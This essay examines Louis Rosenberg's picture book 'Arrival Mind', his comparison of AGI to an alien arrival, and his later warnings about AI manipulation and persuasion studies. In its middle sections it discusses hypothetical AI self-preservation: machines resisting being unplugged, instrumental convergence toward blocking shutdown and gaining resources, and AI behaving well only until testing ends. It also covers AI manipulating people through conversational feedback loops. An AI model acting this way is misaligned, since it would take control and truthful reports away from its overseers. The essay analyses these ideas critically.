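# Louis Rosenberg's "Arrival Mind" and the comparison of AGI to an alien arrival

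## From a 2017 talk to a picture book for adults in 2020

*Arrival Mind* is a 36-page picture book for adults about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The American engineer Louis Rosenberg wrote it, Anastasia Khmelevska illustrated it, and Outland Pictures published it in the second half of 2020. It consists of a rhyming poem of about two hundred words and a prose afterword called "closing thoughts". Rosenberg claims that people should fear a superintelligent AI built on Earth as much as they would fear an alien species on its way here. He had made this comparison in a 2017 talk in Kansas City, and he repeated it in essays in 2022 and 2023.

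Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across nearly all tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Rosenberg often speaks instead of "sentient" AI, by which he means AI with a sense of self that brings subjective experience and a will of its own. A machine might be superintelligent without experiencing anything, and many animals are presumably sentient without being clever, but in 2017 Rosenberg spoke as though sentience and superintelligence would arrive together.

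Engineers build such systems by training a model rather than writing rules one by one. The model is a very large mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. For each example in the training data, a program measures how far the model's output is from the desired one and automatically adjusts each number slightly to reduce the error. After a huge number of these adjustments, the model can do things that no engineer spelled out. Much of what Rosenberg says about the strangeness of artificial minds is based on this process.

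### Rosenberg and the Kansas City talk

Rosenberg studied mechanical engineering at Stanford and in the early 1990s built Virtual Fixtures for the US Air Force, one of the first immersive augmented reality systems. Augmented reality adds computer-made sensations to a person's perception of the real world. Users of Virtual Fixtures wore an upper-body exoskeleton and steered two real robots, and the added sensations helped them with the task. In 1993 he founded Immersion Corporation, which develops and licenses touch-feedback technology, and ran it until 2000. He later taught at California Polytechnic State University. According to a company press release on PRWeb (2017), he launched Unanimous AI in 2015. The company sells technology for combining the judgments of groups of people. He also writes fiction. According to the science fiction site MetaStellar, his work includes three graphic novels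 and a web series, and he tries to put technologists' real problems into his stories.

On 18 August 2017, Rosenberg gave a talk called "New Hope for Humans in an A.I. World" to a sold-out audience of more than 4,000 at TEDxKC, a local offshoot of the TED conferences. Unanimous AI's page on the event has the same title. Rosenberg began by congratulating the audience on belonging to the most intelligent species on Earth, then told them this was about to change because an alien intelligence was heading for humanity at breakneck speed. As Startland News reported in *TEDxKC speaker Louis Rosenberg* (2017), he granted that experts thought it might be decades away, but he did not think the delay made it less dangerous. He said the alien would have its own values, morals and interests, and if it behaved anything like humans, it would put those interests first at the expense of every other creature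 it met. He then revealed that it would come from a research lab at Google, Facebook or a leading university.

Rosenberg was already using the book's central device three years before it came out, but the remedy he proposed in the talk was quite different. He told the audience that he had worried about sentient AI since his first graduate course on neural networks, and had seen no way out until he asked how other species coped when they needed to get smarter fast. He concluded that they think together. Birds flock, fish school and bees swarm, and the group finds better solutions than any member could. Humans, he complained in remarks carried by PRWeb, combine their views through votes, polls and surveys, which push people to harden their positions. His company's software instead links people online in real-time feedback loops until the group converges on an answer. He called the result a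 "hive mind", and argued that it could become a superintelligence that shares human values because it is made of humans.

This was his own product, and the evidence for it in the press release is thin. The company lists its successful predictions of the first four horses in the Kentucky Derby, the Oscars, the Super Bowl and the rise of Donald Trump, but it doesn't count its misses, so the list is little evidence of accuracy. Rosenberg also said that swarms average "about 130% amplification in intelligence" over their individual members, without giving a unit for intelligence or making clear whether he meant 1.3 or 2.3 times as much. Even if he meant 2.3 times, it is hard to see why a swarm could compete with the kind of alien he had just described.

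Rosenberg's undated guest post *The Rise of the Human Hive Mind* makes the same case in writing and is closer to the book's story. He puts the arrival 20 to 50 years away, depending on the expert. He imagines an intelligence that at first looks harmless, even childlike, and then works its way into computer networks and critical infrastructure. It would understand people completely, he writes, because they would have told it everything they know. Apart from the swarms, the post contains most of what *Arrival Mind* tells in rhyme.

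### A book with several birthdays

Listings give different release dates for *Arrival Mind*. Kirkus Reviews gives 23 August 2020. BookLife, an offshoot of the trade magazine Publishers Weekly for self-published authors, announced hardcover, paperback and e-book versions for 25 October. The San Francisco Book Review, in its review of *Arrival Mind* (2020), gives 31 October for the same ISBN that Kirkus lists. A hardcover with another ISBN is dated 1 December. The listings seem to describe one short book whose release was staggered or delayed, with reviews of advance copies appearing from late September.

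*Arrival Mind* was probably self-published, or close to it. Its publisher, Outland, also publishes Rosenberg's graphic novels and shares its name with Outland Research, a technology company he founded in 2002. The book's description on Reedsy, a site for independent authors, includes a pledge to give 20% of the profits to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI and other powerful technologies.

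Shops now also sell a very cheap e-book. Apple Books, in its listing of *Arrival Mind*, charges $0.99 for it, and Booktopia, an Australian bookseller, charges $1.99. The blurb says that the book has "stood the test of time", which could suggest a revised edition, but the evidence is against one. The e-book has the same 36 pages, and neither shop calls it new or revised. The best clue is a hardcover. Past Forward, in its listing of *Arrival Mind*, sells it with the original 2020 blurb, while ComicMix's page for *Arrival Mind* has the newer blurb against the identical ISBN. The publisher seems to have rewritten the advertising and left the book alone. (Apple's release date of 31 December 2019 is surely a mistake, since the blurb beneath it says 2020.)

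The pitch has changed. The new wording uses the terms "automated AI agents" and "Arrival Mind Paradox", the second of which appears in none of the 2020 reviews, and it omits the pledge to the Future of Life Institute.

### The poem and the closing thoughts

The poem is about someone called only "he". In Kirkus Reviews' summary, he arrives on Earth out of software, not from another planet. He shows off ("He dazzled us with mental feats that left us feeling small"), and unnamed voices tell everyone not to worry, because his cleverness will benefit them all. With "a billion eyes and ears", he comes to run the power plants, factories and farms. People love the convenience, but he tracks everything they do and say, and his power grows as they rely on him more.

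People have a fallback, which BookLife quotes: "if he ever turns on us, / We'll simply pull the plug". It fails, though reviewers differ a little on how. According to BookLife, people lose their nerve when the time comes. Jessica Nelson-Tyers, reviewing *Arrival Mind* for the magazine Andromeda Spaceways, describes pictures in which they try to pull the plug and cannot. The distinction matters because a society that is afraid to switch off the machine that feeds it has a different problem from one whose machine resists being switched off. The poem is too short to settle which Rosenberg means, and he may well mean both.

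The narrator makes the comparison in hindsight, with regret: "We should have feared him as we would / If from a distant star". The narrator adds that an arrival from nearby called for the same fear as one from far away. The lines are in ballad metre, eight syllables and then six, which is also common in hymns and nursery rhymes. Nelson-Tyers found that the rhythm stuck in the mind like a song.

In the closing thoughts, Rosenberg drops the rhyme and tells his readers that nobody makes artificial minds by writing out careful rules. In a passage that Nelson-Tyers quotes, Rosenberg says intelligence appears only after such minds have made many millions of "tiny changes to their own structure". That is a fair description of training for a lay reader, but "their own" makes the system sound more self-made than it is, because the changes come from a procedure that engineers write and run.

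Rosenberg then argues that training a machine on human data won't make it somewhat human, contrary to what people assume. The San Francisco Book Review quoted his line that "we train AI systems to know humans, not to be human". He says such a system uses the data to become skilled at predicting people and swaying their opinions. This seems to be the point that readers took away. The Reedsy reviewer was "terrified" to learn it, and a reader on Goodreads ended a review with a rough version of the quoted line.

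Rosenberg's advice in the afterword is brief. He argues that nobody can stop AI from advancing, so people must prepare for it. He wants AI to guide people rather than replace them, proposes a ban on selling systems that manipulate people's decisions and views, and ends with a list of nonprofits that work on AI's dangers. No reviewer mentions swarms or hive minds, the remedy that took up much of the 2017 talk. By 2020 he had apparently dropped it or reduced it to the idea that AI should support human judgment, which is also how Unanimous AI describes its business.

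### What the pictures do

The book has so few words on each page that much of the argument is in Khmelevska's drawings. Kirkus Reviews describes them as chalk-like, with soft greys and pastels at the start and darker pages as "he" takes over. Nelson-Tyers mentions graphs, slogans and symbols scattered about while the AI dazzles the world, then bleak, inky scenes once people want to be rid of it.

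The AI is a bundle of wires with huge eyes and a head made from a television and a satellite dish. Its cords spread from page to page until they wrap the Earth like restraints. One Goodreads reader remembered wires tipped with eyeballs. Cords are a good choice because the same wire that delivers a service can also be used to watch the customer and eventually restrain them. The poem takes several lines to move from convenience to captivity, and the drawings show that change by tightening the cords.

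Khmelevska also draws an ordinary alien from space. According to Nelson-Tyers, it looks far more relatable than the AI, standing with its arms crossed, evidently annoyed that somebody else has taken over the planet first. The joke makes Rosenberg's point better than the verse does, because people could imagine dealing with an annoyed creature that has arms, while the AI from the lab has cables and is gripping missiles.

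The picture-book format, however, makes the AI seem more human, though Rosenberg insists in the afterword that such a mind will never think, feel or be like a human one. A picture book needs a character, so the AI becomes a villain called "he", with a sort of face and a career. BookLife called the figure "vaguely anthropomorphic", and a much stranger protagonist would probably lose readers.

### Whom the book addresses

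Rosenberg wrote for people who do not read about AI. The San Francisco Book Review thought the book was for anyone who has ever touched a piece of technology, including smart televisions, phones and gadgets that add items to a shopping list. The publisher designed the hardcover for the coffee table, as a "conversation starter", and at least one reader on Goodreads reported that it led to a long talk about AI with her husband. The newer blurb on ComicMix adds policymakers and regulators to the general public as intended readers. It says the book can be read in minutes, and one reader finished it in about five.

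Brevity partly explains why the book takes the form of a children's picture book. BookLife also thought the simple rhymes and crayon-like lettering matched the AI's apparent innocence, making the book disarming in the same way as its subject. A Goodreads reader guessed that the format was meant to soften a serious message. Nelson-Tyers points out that other picture books for adults are often comedies or parodies made unsuitable for children by horror or swearing, such as the well-known *Go the F\*\*k to Sleep*. She considers this one different because it is a short thesis on a question too grim for small children.

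The picture-book form can also mislead readers into thinking the book is for children. One Goodreads reader loved the rhymes but worried that a child would have nightmares. Another planned to use the book in home schooling with older children.

### Reception

Kirkus Reviews called the book "a delightful, ominous, and edifying look at a menacing future", the San Francisco Book Review gave it five out of five stars, and Reedsy marked it a must-read. Nelson-Tyers thought Rosenberg had done an excellent job if he wanted to draw people into a deeper conversation.

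BookLife gave top marks for the cover, typography, illustrations and editing. Its most useful objection was that the story never specifies what could go wrong. People depend on the AI and fail to switch it off, but the reader has to imagine the harm. BookLife considered the result closer to an inspired public service announcement than to a full story. The review also called the closing thoughts "gratifyingly concrete", but the two sentences it quotes in support, that nobody can stop AI and that people must prepare, are about as vague as the poem. The passage on predicting and influencing people answers the objection better because it names a mechanism and a harm, but it is not part of the story.

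Of the 33 readers who rated the book on Goodreads, 15 gave it five stars, 15 gave it four and three gave it three. The average is about 4.4, but the sample is small and far from random. Half of the 22 written reviews state that the reader had a free or advance copy, and people who ask for a free picture book about AI risk are likely to enjoy it. One of those 11 reviews is a repeat of the Reedsy review.

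Some readers who received free copies still criticized the book. One, who got a copy from the publisher, found the prose "a little one-sided" but acknowledged that nobody can expect much evidence in so short a book. Another, who had an advance copy, complained that nothing really happens and that the story lacks conflict, but thought the afterword was worth reading. Someone else wished Rosenberg had left the afterword out because they felt it made a thought-provoking book preachy. The most substantial complaint came from a reader who gave the book three and a half stars. She wrote that Rosenberg says AI should only advise people, but that he could have given examples of how to limit it to that role. She acknowledged that fear might help people prepare, though she did not think that instilling it was the goal.

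The poem was also nominated for the 2021 Rhysling Award, a prize for science fiction and fantasy poetry. Members of the Science Fiction & Fantasy Poetry Association make the nominations. Each member may nominate two poems, and the short category takes poems of up to 49 lines, according to the *Rhysling Award* entry in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. *Arrival Mind* was one of 98 short poems on the association's list, which also included 65 long ones. It did not finish in the top three; Linda D. Addison's "Summer Time(lessness)" won. If about as many members made nominations as the 115 who voted, they could make about 230 nominations, and the list had 163 poems, so one or two nominations could have been enough to get a poem listed. Outland now advertises *Arrival Mind* as "award-winning", but the only honour its blurb mentions is this nomination.

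### The companion book

In July 2021 Outland published Rosenberg's second picture book for adults, *One of Us*, also 36 pages long, with black-and-white drawings by Olha Bondarenko. According to the publisher's description on the website of the bookshop Abbey's, the book is about the morality of building machines that think and feel.

The plot of *One of Us* (2021) is a small Frankenstein story. A scientist assembles a being from circuit boards, chips and software and switches it on, and the being asks what it is for. According to the San Francisco Book Review, the scientist replies that it exists to think like humans and to be like them. *Arrival Mind* says in its closing thoughts that AI training does not produce such a being, so the two books begin from opposite premises about the machine. The being in *One of Us* is close enough to human to ask the scientist what humans are for.

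## The argument and how it changed between 2020 and 2023

Rosenberg makes his argument in pieces, across the poem, its afterword, an essay for the website Big Think in early 2022, another for the technology news site VentureBeat that May, and an essay for Elon University in November 2023. He never numbers his premises, but put together they come to roughly this:

1. Engineers will build an AGI with a will of its own.
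2. Like every intelligent creature we know, it will put its own interests first.
3. Training on human data will teach it to know humans, not to be human, so we can't count on it to share our values.
4. It will understand us, and we won't understand it.
5. We would dread a distant species with these traits if it were on its way to Earth.
6. So we should dread the AGI as well.

The last step relies on the unstated principle that where a mind comes from doesn't affect how dangerous it is. Rosenberg expects his readers to fear an alien already, and asks why they would stop on learning that it comes from a university or a company.

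Rosenberg bases his claim about understanding on how training works. In his May 2022 VentureBeat essay, he writes that training produces an intelligence with inner workings "far too complex for us to comprehend". Its builders would then have no readable design to consult, while the machine would have decades of data on how people behave.

### Earlier alien comparisons

Others had compared AI to an alien arrival before Rosenberg did. The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the comparison in a 2014 newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They imagined a superior civilisation sending word that it would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether we would answer, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought the world was treating AI in more or less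 this way. *When Push Comes to Shove in the Race for AI Systems* (2023), an ISM article for supply-chain managers, reports that Russell was still telling a version of the story, with humanity now replying that it is out of the office.

This joke is about preparation. Hawking and his co-authors called AI potentially the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and complained that there was little serious research on the risks outside a few nonprofit institutes. They did not claim that the machine would be selfish or conscious, so they have much less to defend than Rosenberg does, because sensible people would prepare for visitors even without knowing their intentions.

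Rosenberg's version depends on readers fearing alien visitors. Scientific American's *Alien horror* describes Hawking warning television viewers that real aliens might come looking for resources and be as hostile as Europeans were to the natives of the New World. The post's writer was less convinced and wondered whether people who worry like this are "nervous nellies". A reader who agrees with the writer may not fear Rosenberg's aliens either.

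### "Just like" or "far more"

Rosenberg reaches two different conclusions and tends to treat them as one. In the poem, people should have feared the near arrival "just like" a far one. By May 2022 he was writing that an alien intelligence born here is "far more dangerous" than one from afar. In November 2023, when Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked how AI would change life by 2040, he replied that we should fear it "far more". He introduces the 2023 passage as a paraphrase of the book, so readers can easily miss that the claim is stronger. The publisher's blurb at Apple Books still has the milder wording, "no less dangerous".

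The milder conclusion follows if the two minds share the traits that frighten us. The stronger one requires a difference between them, which Rosenberg finds in the premise about understanding. The AI will know people from its first day, whereas visitors would presumably have to learn about them. Outlook India, a news magazine that repeated the comparison, quotes the Big Think version, in which the home-built aliens have trained "on our wants, needs, and motivations". Both later essays repeat, almost word for word, that such minds will know everything about us from the moment they arrive.

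Rosenberg supports this by arguing that we would be terrified if creatures in spaceships had such deep knowledge of our habits. We probably would be, but this only shows that knowledge of us makes a visitor more frightening. To reach "far more dangerous", he also has to assume that nothing else about the visitors makes up for their ignorance of us. A species that can cross interstellar space would bring technology we couldn't match, and it might have spent decades listening to our broadcasts on the way.

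In the poem, the AI is already running the power plants and farms by the time anyone worries, an advantage that aliens arriving by starship would not have. Rosenberg's essays emphasize this less than the AI's knowledge, though it is probably the stronger argument.

By October 2023 Rosenberg was using the name "Arrival Mind Paradox" for the gap between what people fear and what he thinks they should fear. *Writings*, his list of his own publications, includes two essays from that month with the phrase in their titles. The gap is a paradox only in a loose sense, because people who reject one of the premises aren't contradicting themselves. In the VentureBeat essay, he explains the gap by predicting that engineers will give these minds friendly faces and voices, and that we will feel some kinship with a thing we made ourselves.

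### From "can't stop AI" to a ban

The basic argument stayed much the same between 2020 and 2023, but the dates, the account of the machine's inner life and the remedies all changed.

| | *Arrival Mind* (2020) | VentureBeat (May 2022) | Imagining the Digital Future Center (November 2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | Within 20 years or longer, in Rosenberg's later paraphrase | Within 30 years or far sooner | Likely by 2040 |
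| Inner life | Never thinks or feels like us | Intelligent and self-aware | Superintelligent and sentient |
| Can people stop it? | No | No | They should ban research toward sentience |
| Other remedies | Ban the sale of manipulative AI; use AI to guide people | Regulate AI that monitors and manipulates; keep humans in the loop | Outlaw manipulative AI; keep humans in the loop; avoid over-reliance |

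Rosenberg's dates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. His 2022 date was for the first AI to reach human-level cognition. In 2023 he expected both superintelligence and sentience within 17 years, although the two together are harder to achieve. In a teaser for an April 2026 essay in *Posts Tagged Louis Rosenberg*, he gives AI four to seven years to reshape society, but that forecast is about AI's effects, not about when a machine will become sentient.

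In 2022, Rosenberg recommended keeping a human in the loop as a way of using AI to support human judgment. This means that a person must make or approve a decision that AI informs. By 2023, he wanted a human in the loop for all critical decisions and vital infrastructure.

His call for a ban was a bigger change. In 2022 he dismissed the idea of stopping AI, arguing that "no innovation has ever been contained". That was too sweeping even then, since law and professional disapproval have so far held back human reproductive cloning. In the spring of 2023 he signed an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of large-scale systems for at least six months. In VentureBeat's *Why AI might need to take a time out*, he wrote that he wished society had a few more years to prepare, but that six months was better than nothing. He was worried there about people using AI to manipulate the public,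 and said he did not expect existing systems to become sentient. By November he wanted a worldwide ban on research that pushes AI toward sentience until people have a better idea of whether it can end well.

Rosenberg might reply that he proposed to ban only one line of research, not AI in general. He could consistently think that possible and a general ban hopeless. But he admits that his proposed ban is "a tall order", and by the end of the essay he softens "ban" to "restrict". He doesn't explain who would enforce it or how an inspector would recognise a step toward sentience.

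There are also options between treating AI as unstoppable and banning it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff from several rival AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support international work on tools for pacing development. They were especially worried about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause.

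### Scaling and attention schema theory

The proposed ban makes sense only if creating sentience requires deliberate research, and Rosenberg thinks it does. He wrote in 2023 that scaling up language models (making them bigger and training them on more data) would not be enough to produce superintelligence or sentience. He expected significant changes to the models' basic architecture to come before either.

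Researchers were already arguing about scaling when Rosenberg's May 2022 essay came out. A few days later, VentureBeat ran a follow-up by its editor Sharon Goldman, who reported, without giving figures, that the essay had drawn "massive online traffic". She partly credited its search-friendly title, *Prepare for arrival: Tech pioneer warns of alien invasion*. That same week, Nando de Freitas, a researcher at Google's DeepMind, had announced that "The Game is Over!" after DeepMind unveiled Gato, a single model that could stack blocks and write poetry. De Freitas thought the remaining work was to increase scale and improve memory, data and efficiency.

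Goldman quoted two sceptics against Rosenberg. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, denied that there is any such thing as AGI, because even humans are specialised. He thought scaling was necessary but that researchers still lacked some fundamental concepts, and that nobody knew how many. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the field, objected that Gato did not learn like a child or understand language, and that nobody could trust it with critical tasks. Goldman concluded, with some relief, that most experts didn't expect the invasion soon. Two sceptics are too few to show what most experts think, and Rosenberg had allowed up to 30 years. Rosenberg gave a date of 2040 even though he agreed with LeCun that scaling wasn't enough, which LeCun took as a reason not to give a date.

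Rosenberg looked for the missing architecture in attention schema theory, which the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano developed. He explains the theory with the example of a lion in the grass. A person who sees the lion has to work out whether it is watching her or the deer between them, so her brain builds a rough model of where the lion's attention is and treats the lion as something with intentions. On this theory, her brain also models its own attention as it moves from the lion to the wind to her hunger. It personifies that model too, which gives her the impression of being a self who wants things and directs her own mind.

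If that is right, engineers could in principle give a machine the same kind of model. Rosenberg acknowledges that this is one theory among many. The theory seeks to explain why a brain believes it has experiences and intentions. Even if it is correct, it doesn't obviously explain why a machine with such a model would pursue its own goals, or why those goals would be hostile.

Whether engineers can build a conscious machine is an open question. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) recalls that he and 18 co-authors found "no obvious technological barriers" to building one under a wide range of mainstream scientific views of consciousness. VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, points out that other theories rule out consciousness in neural networks running on ordinary chips.

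### Does the danger depend on consciousness?

Graziano himself favors nearly the opposite policy to Rosenberg's. In *Is Conscious AI Safer Than The Alternative?*, a PRISM podcast episode, he argues that companies are building sociopathic machines, and that conscious AI is less risky than "zombie AI", which would have no inner experience. He reasons that a machine must be able to attribute consciousness to people before it can treat them with care. Rosenberg could answer that humans are conscious and have still done considerable harm. VanRullen notes that the existential threats so far, such as nuclear proliferation, have come mainly from humans.

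VanRullen himself thinks consciousness makes little direct difference to the danger, which he says comes from intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in many different settings. Making a dim machine conscious would give nobody reason to panic, because it would still be dim. He also quotes a thought experiment of Russell's, in which you analyse a program and conclude that running it will destroy the human race. Russell argues that learning the program will also be conscious shouldn't change your prediction.

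In *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Susan Schneider raised the possibility that advanced aliens lack consciousness. Lacking consciousness would hardly make a fleet of them more welcome.

Rosenberg can drop the claim that AGI would be sentient and keep his main argument. "A will of its own" could mean that the system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, without wanting anything, much as a chess program pursues checkmate. He would then no longer have to defend a theory of consciousness. In April 2023 he granted that AI systems "don't need a will of their own to be dangerous", though he was referring to the danger of people misusing them.

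Rosenberg's ban on sentience research is harder to defend, because laboratories could obey it fully and still build a dangerous superintelligence. The best defence is what VanRullen calls "conscious supremacy", the possibility that some advanced abilities, such as general reasoning or monitoring one's own thinking, depend on the same algorithms as consciousness. If so, companies trying to build superintelligence would have to build conscious machines, knowingly or not, and the ban would hold back both. VanRullen also allows that a conscious AI might turn on people because they had mistreated it. He treats both possibilities as special cases, and Rosenberg doesn't argue for either.

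### Would it put itself first?

Rosenberg grew more confident that the machine would be selfish. In the 2017 talk he said it would put its own interests first "if it behaves anything like we do", and he kept that condition in May 2022. By November 2023 he was saying it would "almost certainly" do so, though he had offered no new evidence since the talk.

All the creatures Rosenberg generalises from evolved. Animals that neglected their own survival tended to leave fewer descendants, which explains why the surviving species look after themselves. Training rewards a model for doing well at whatever task its builders set, and self-preservation isn't automatically part of that. The inference is also odd given Rosenberg's insistence that an artificial mind will be profoundly different from any biological brain on Earth, since he predicts its motives from the behaviour of biological brains.

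Instrumental convergence supports the premise better. This is the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay running and gain resources. If a system compares plans by how likely they are to achieve its goal, it will rate a plan that prevents shutdown above an otherwise equal plan that doesn't, because being switched off halfway would probably leave the goal unmet. More money, computing power or access would also improve its chances of achieving most goals. The system doesn't need a survival instinct or feelings about its own death to reason this way. VanRullen makes a similar point when he writes that a very advanced system bent on its goals may have both motive and opportunity to remove obstacles, including humanity.

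Even an ordinary commercial goal can have unpleasant results. Prospect gives the example of a company that uses a machine to sell more IVF services. The machine might learn to bring in more customers later by encouraging people to delay having children, and its builders might never find out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such outcomes "perverse instantiations", in which a machine carries out its instructions in a way nobody wanted.

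Instrumental convergence is only a tendency. It applies most to systems that plan far ahead, and builders can try to give a system goals that discourage it from resisting its owners. As one way to do this, Russell argues in an interview for Aventine that engineers should build machines that are fundamentally uncertain about what people want.

A made-up example shows why this could help. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40% chance of losing her 10. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets her stop the plan, and she stops it only when it is bad, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. A machine that aims to maximize her score should therefore leave the off switch alone. The benefit shrinks if she often makes mistakes, and it disappears once the machine is certain of the plan's value to her.

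### The power cord

An AI's builders have control over it that nobody would have over an alien starship, whose crew would arrive with their aims already settled. The builders choose the AI's training data and what the training rewards, can test it before release, and can delete it and start again.

In *Quote of the day*, the blogger Joe Huffman (2022) put the objection more bluntly three days after the VentureBeat essay appeared. He wrote that a computer's attention span is no longer than its power cord. He also thought the important question was whether the machine came to want to preserve itself and gained power over the physical world, not whether it was humanlike. His commenters doubted that people could rely on unplugging it. One predicted that AIs would band together to protect the cord, another that compact nuclear generators might make it irrelevant, and a third that the machine would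 not leave its power source unguarded for long.

The poem suggests that people may be too dependent on the machine to switch it off. Testing could also fail. If Rosenberg is right that the machine will understand people much better than they understand it, it could tell what its testers hope to see and behave well until the tests are over. VanRullen adds that there is still no widely applicable and successful technique for giving AI systems human-compatible values.

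The builders of an AGI start with an advantage that may not last, but it still counts against the claim that a mind built on Earth is far more dangerous than an alien one. Rosenberg gives this advantage little space in the VentureBeat essay. He writes that we can't assume safeguards will be enough, and cites a Pew Research poll in which few professionals expected the industry to adopt meaningful "ethical AI" practices by 2030. That is a reason to doubt that companies will use their control well, but humans would have no control over an alien starship.

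## Rosenberg's warnings about AI manipulation, 2023 to 2026

*Arrival Mind* mentions a ban on selling manipulative AI only briefly, in its closing thoughts. From 2023 Rosenberg made this his main public cause. He uses the term "AI manipulation problem" for the danger that a conversational AI will try to influence a person, read the reaction and adjust its approach as it talks. His publication list, *Selected Essays, Books, Films*, includes a May 2024 essay, "Agents of Manipulation (the real AI risk)".

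In June 2005 Rosenberg filed a US patent application on "methods and apparatus for conversational advertising". He now cites the application in his papers warning against the idea.

Rosenberg's 2023 essay for the Imagining the Digital Future Center warned about both the arrival of an alien-like AGI and manipulation by AI. Both warnings assume that AI will know humans without being human, and Rosenberg wrote that we are teaching AI systems "to master the game of humans". The alien scenario requires an AGI with a will of its own that uses this skill for itself, while the manipulation problem requires only a chatbot that uses it on behalf of a company, party or government that wants something from the user. The manipulation warning is also much easier to test, because researchers can already give a chatbot a goal and measure whether people change their minds.

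### The feedback loop

Rosenberg borrows his explanation from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering a system toward a target. His example is a thermostat, which compares the temperature of a house with the setting, turns the heat up or down, and then checks again. Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, replaces the house with a person and the temperature setting with a sponsor's goal. The AI then goes through four steps:

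1. It says something intended to move the person toward the goal.
2. It detects the person's reaction in their words or, if it has a microphone and camera, in their voice, face and pupils.
3. It changes its tactics to suit the reaction.
4. It repeats the first three steps, gradually increasing its influence.

He admits that people usually just call this a conversation.

In his most detailed example, from *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2025), Rosenberg imagines a man in a coffeehouse who is wearing augmented reality glasses and looking to buy a car. A sponsor has paid to reach him. While he is looking elsewhere, the system adds a lifelike couple to the next table, chatting within earshot. Once a slight smile or a shift in his gaze shows that he is listening, the couple begin to talk about how happy they are with their new car. He listens more closely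 when they mention the engine, so they move on to performance. He loses interest when they get to the sound system, so they drop it. The man never speaks and doesn't know that anyone is selling him anything.

A text chatbot could run a cruder version of the loop. If a customer types that a car costs too much, the chatbot can switch from praising the engine to discussing monthly payments.

Rosenberg acknowledges that human salespeople do this too, but says AI can also detect facial expressions too brief for people to notice and faint changes in blood flow under the skin. It can also record whether a particular customer is swayed by facts, emotional appeals or insecurity, and use that information next time.

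The thermostat comparison makes AI manipulation sound more dependable than it may be. A thermometer measures the temperature the thermostat controls, and turning on the heat reliably warms the house. But a wider pupil might mean interest, mental effort or a dimmer room, and no argument reliably persuades someone to buy a car. The loop is limited by how accurately the AI reads the person and how well its next argument suits them.

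### Seven asymmetries

In the augmented reality paper Rosenberg lists seven "asymmetries", or advantages that an AI agent would have over the person talking to it.

| Asymmetry | The AI's advantage |
| --- | --- |
| Familiarity | It may have the person's age, interests, politics and tastes, while the person knows nothing about it |
| Emotional | It reads the person's feelings, but its own voice and expressions are fabricated |
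| Continuity | It learns which tactics work on the person, and can come back as a different character |
| Information | It can draw on a vast pool of facts and pick favourable ones faster than anyone can check them |
| Strategic | Its developers can train it in sales, negotiation, psychology and game theory |
| Intelligence | It may soon reason and plan better than the person |
| Authority | People may defer to it because they believe it is smarter than they are |

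Some of his evidence is weak. He cites DeepNash, a DeepMind system that learned to bluff in the board game Stratego, to show that AI can strategize, but bluffing in a board game is very different from persuading someone to buy a car.

The familiarity, emotional and continuity advantages depend on knowing the particular person, but an AI could have the other four over a complete stranger. Rosenberg doesn't separate knowledge of a particular person from knowledge of people in general, though the difference matters for his argument. A model that has learned how people argue from vast amounts of text has the kind of knowledge of humans the book meant, even if it has no information about the person it is talking to.

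### Does personal data make AI more persuasive?

Researchers have mostly tested this by personalising persuasion with facts about the individual. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant faced either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

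GPT-4 with personal data was the most persuasive debater. The odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than in debates between two people without such data. When GPT-4 with the data and a human differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Without the data, the odds of greater agreement were 21.9% higher than the same human baseline, but that difference could easily be chance. The data did not detectably help human debaters.

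The original paper's conclusion that personalisation had made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive rested on a calculation error, which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported in an *Author Correction* in September 2026. The error was in the direct comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data. The corrected estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase (P = 0.07), so the data might have helped a great deal or not at all. The experiment is also weak evidence about deep convictions, because the researchers assigned participants a side at random, and GPT-4's advantage over humans was not significant on the topics where people tend to have the strongest opinions.

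A much larger study found that personalisation made language models slightly more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), later published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They tested three ways of personalising the conversations, from putting the participant's initial views in the prompt to training models on views and demographics. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method added more than one point.

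Other changes had much larger effects. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Models tended to be more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, though many of those claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. This is good evidence for Rosenberg's warning about information asymmetry, that an AI could overwhelm people with facts they had no time to check.

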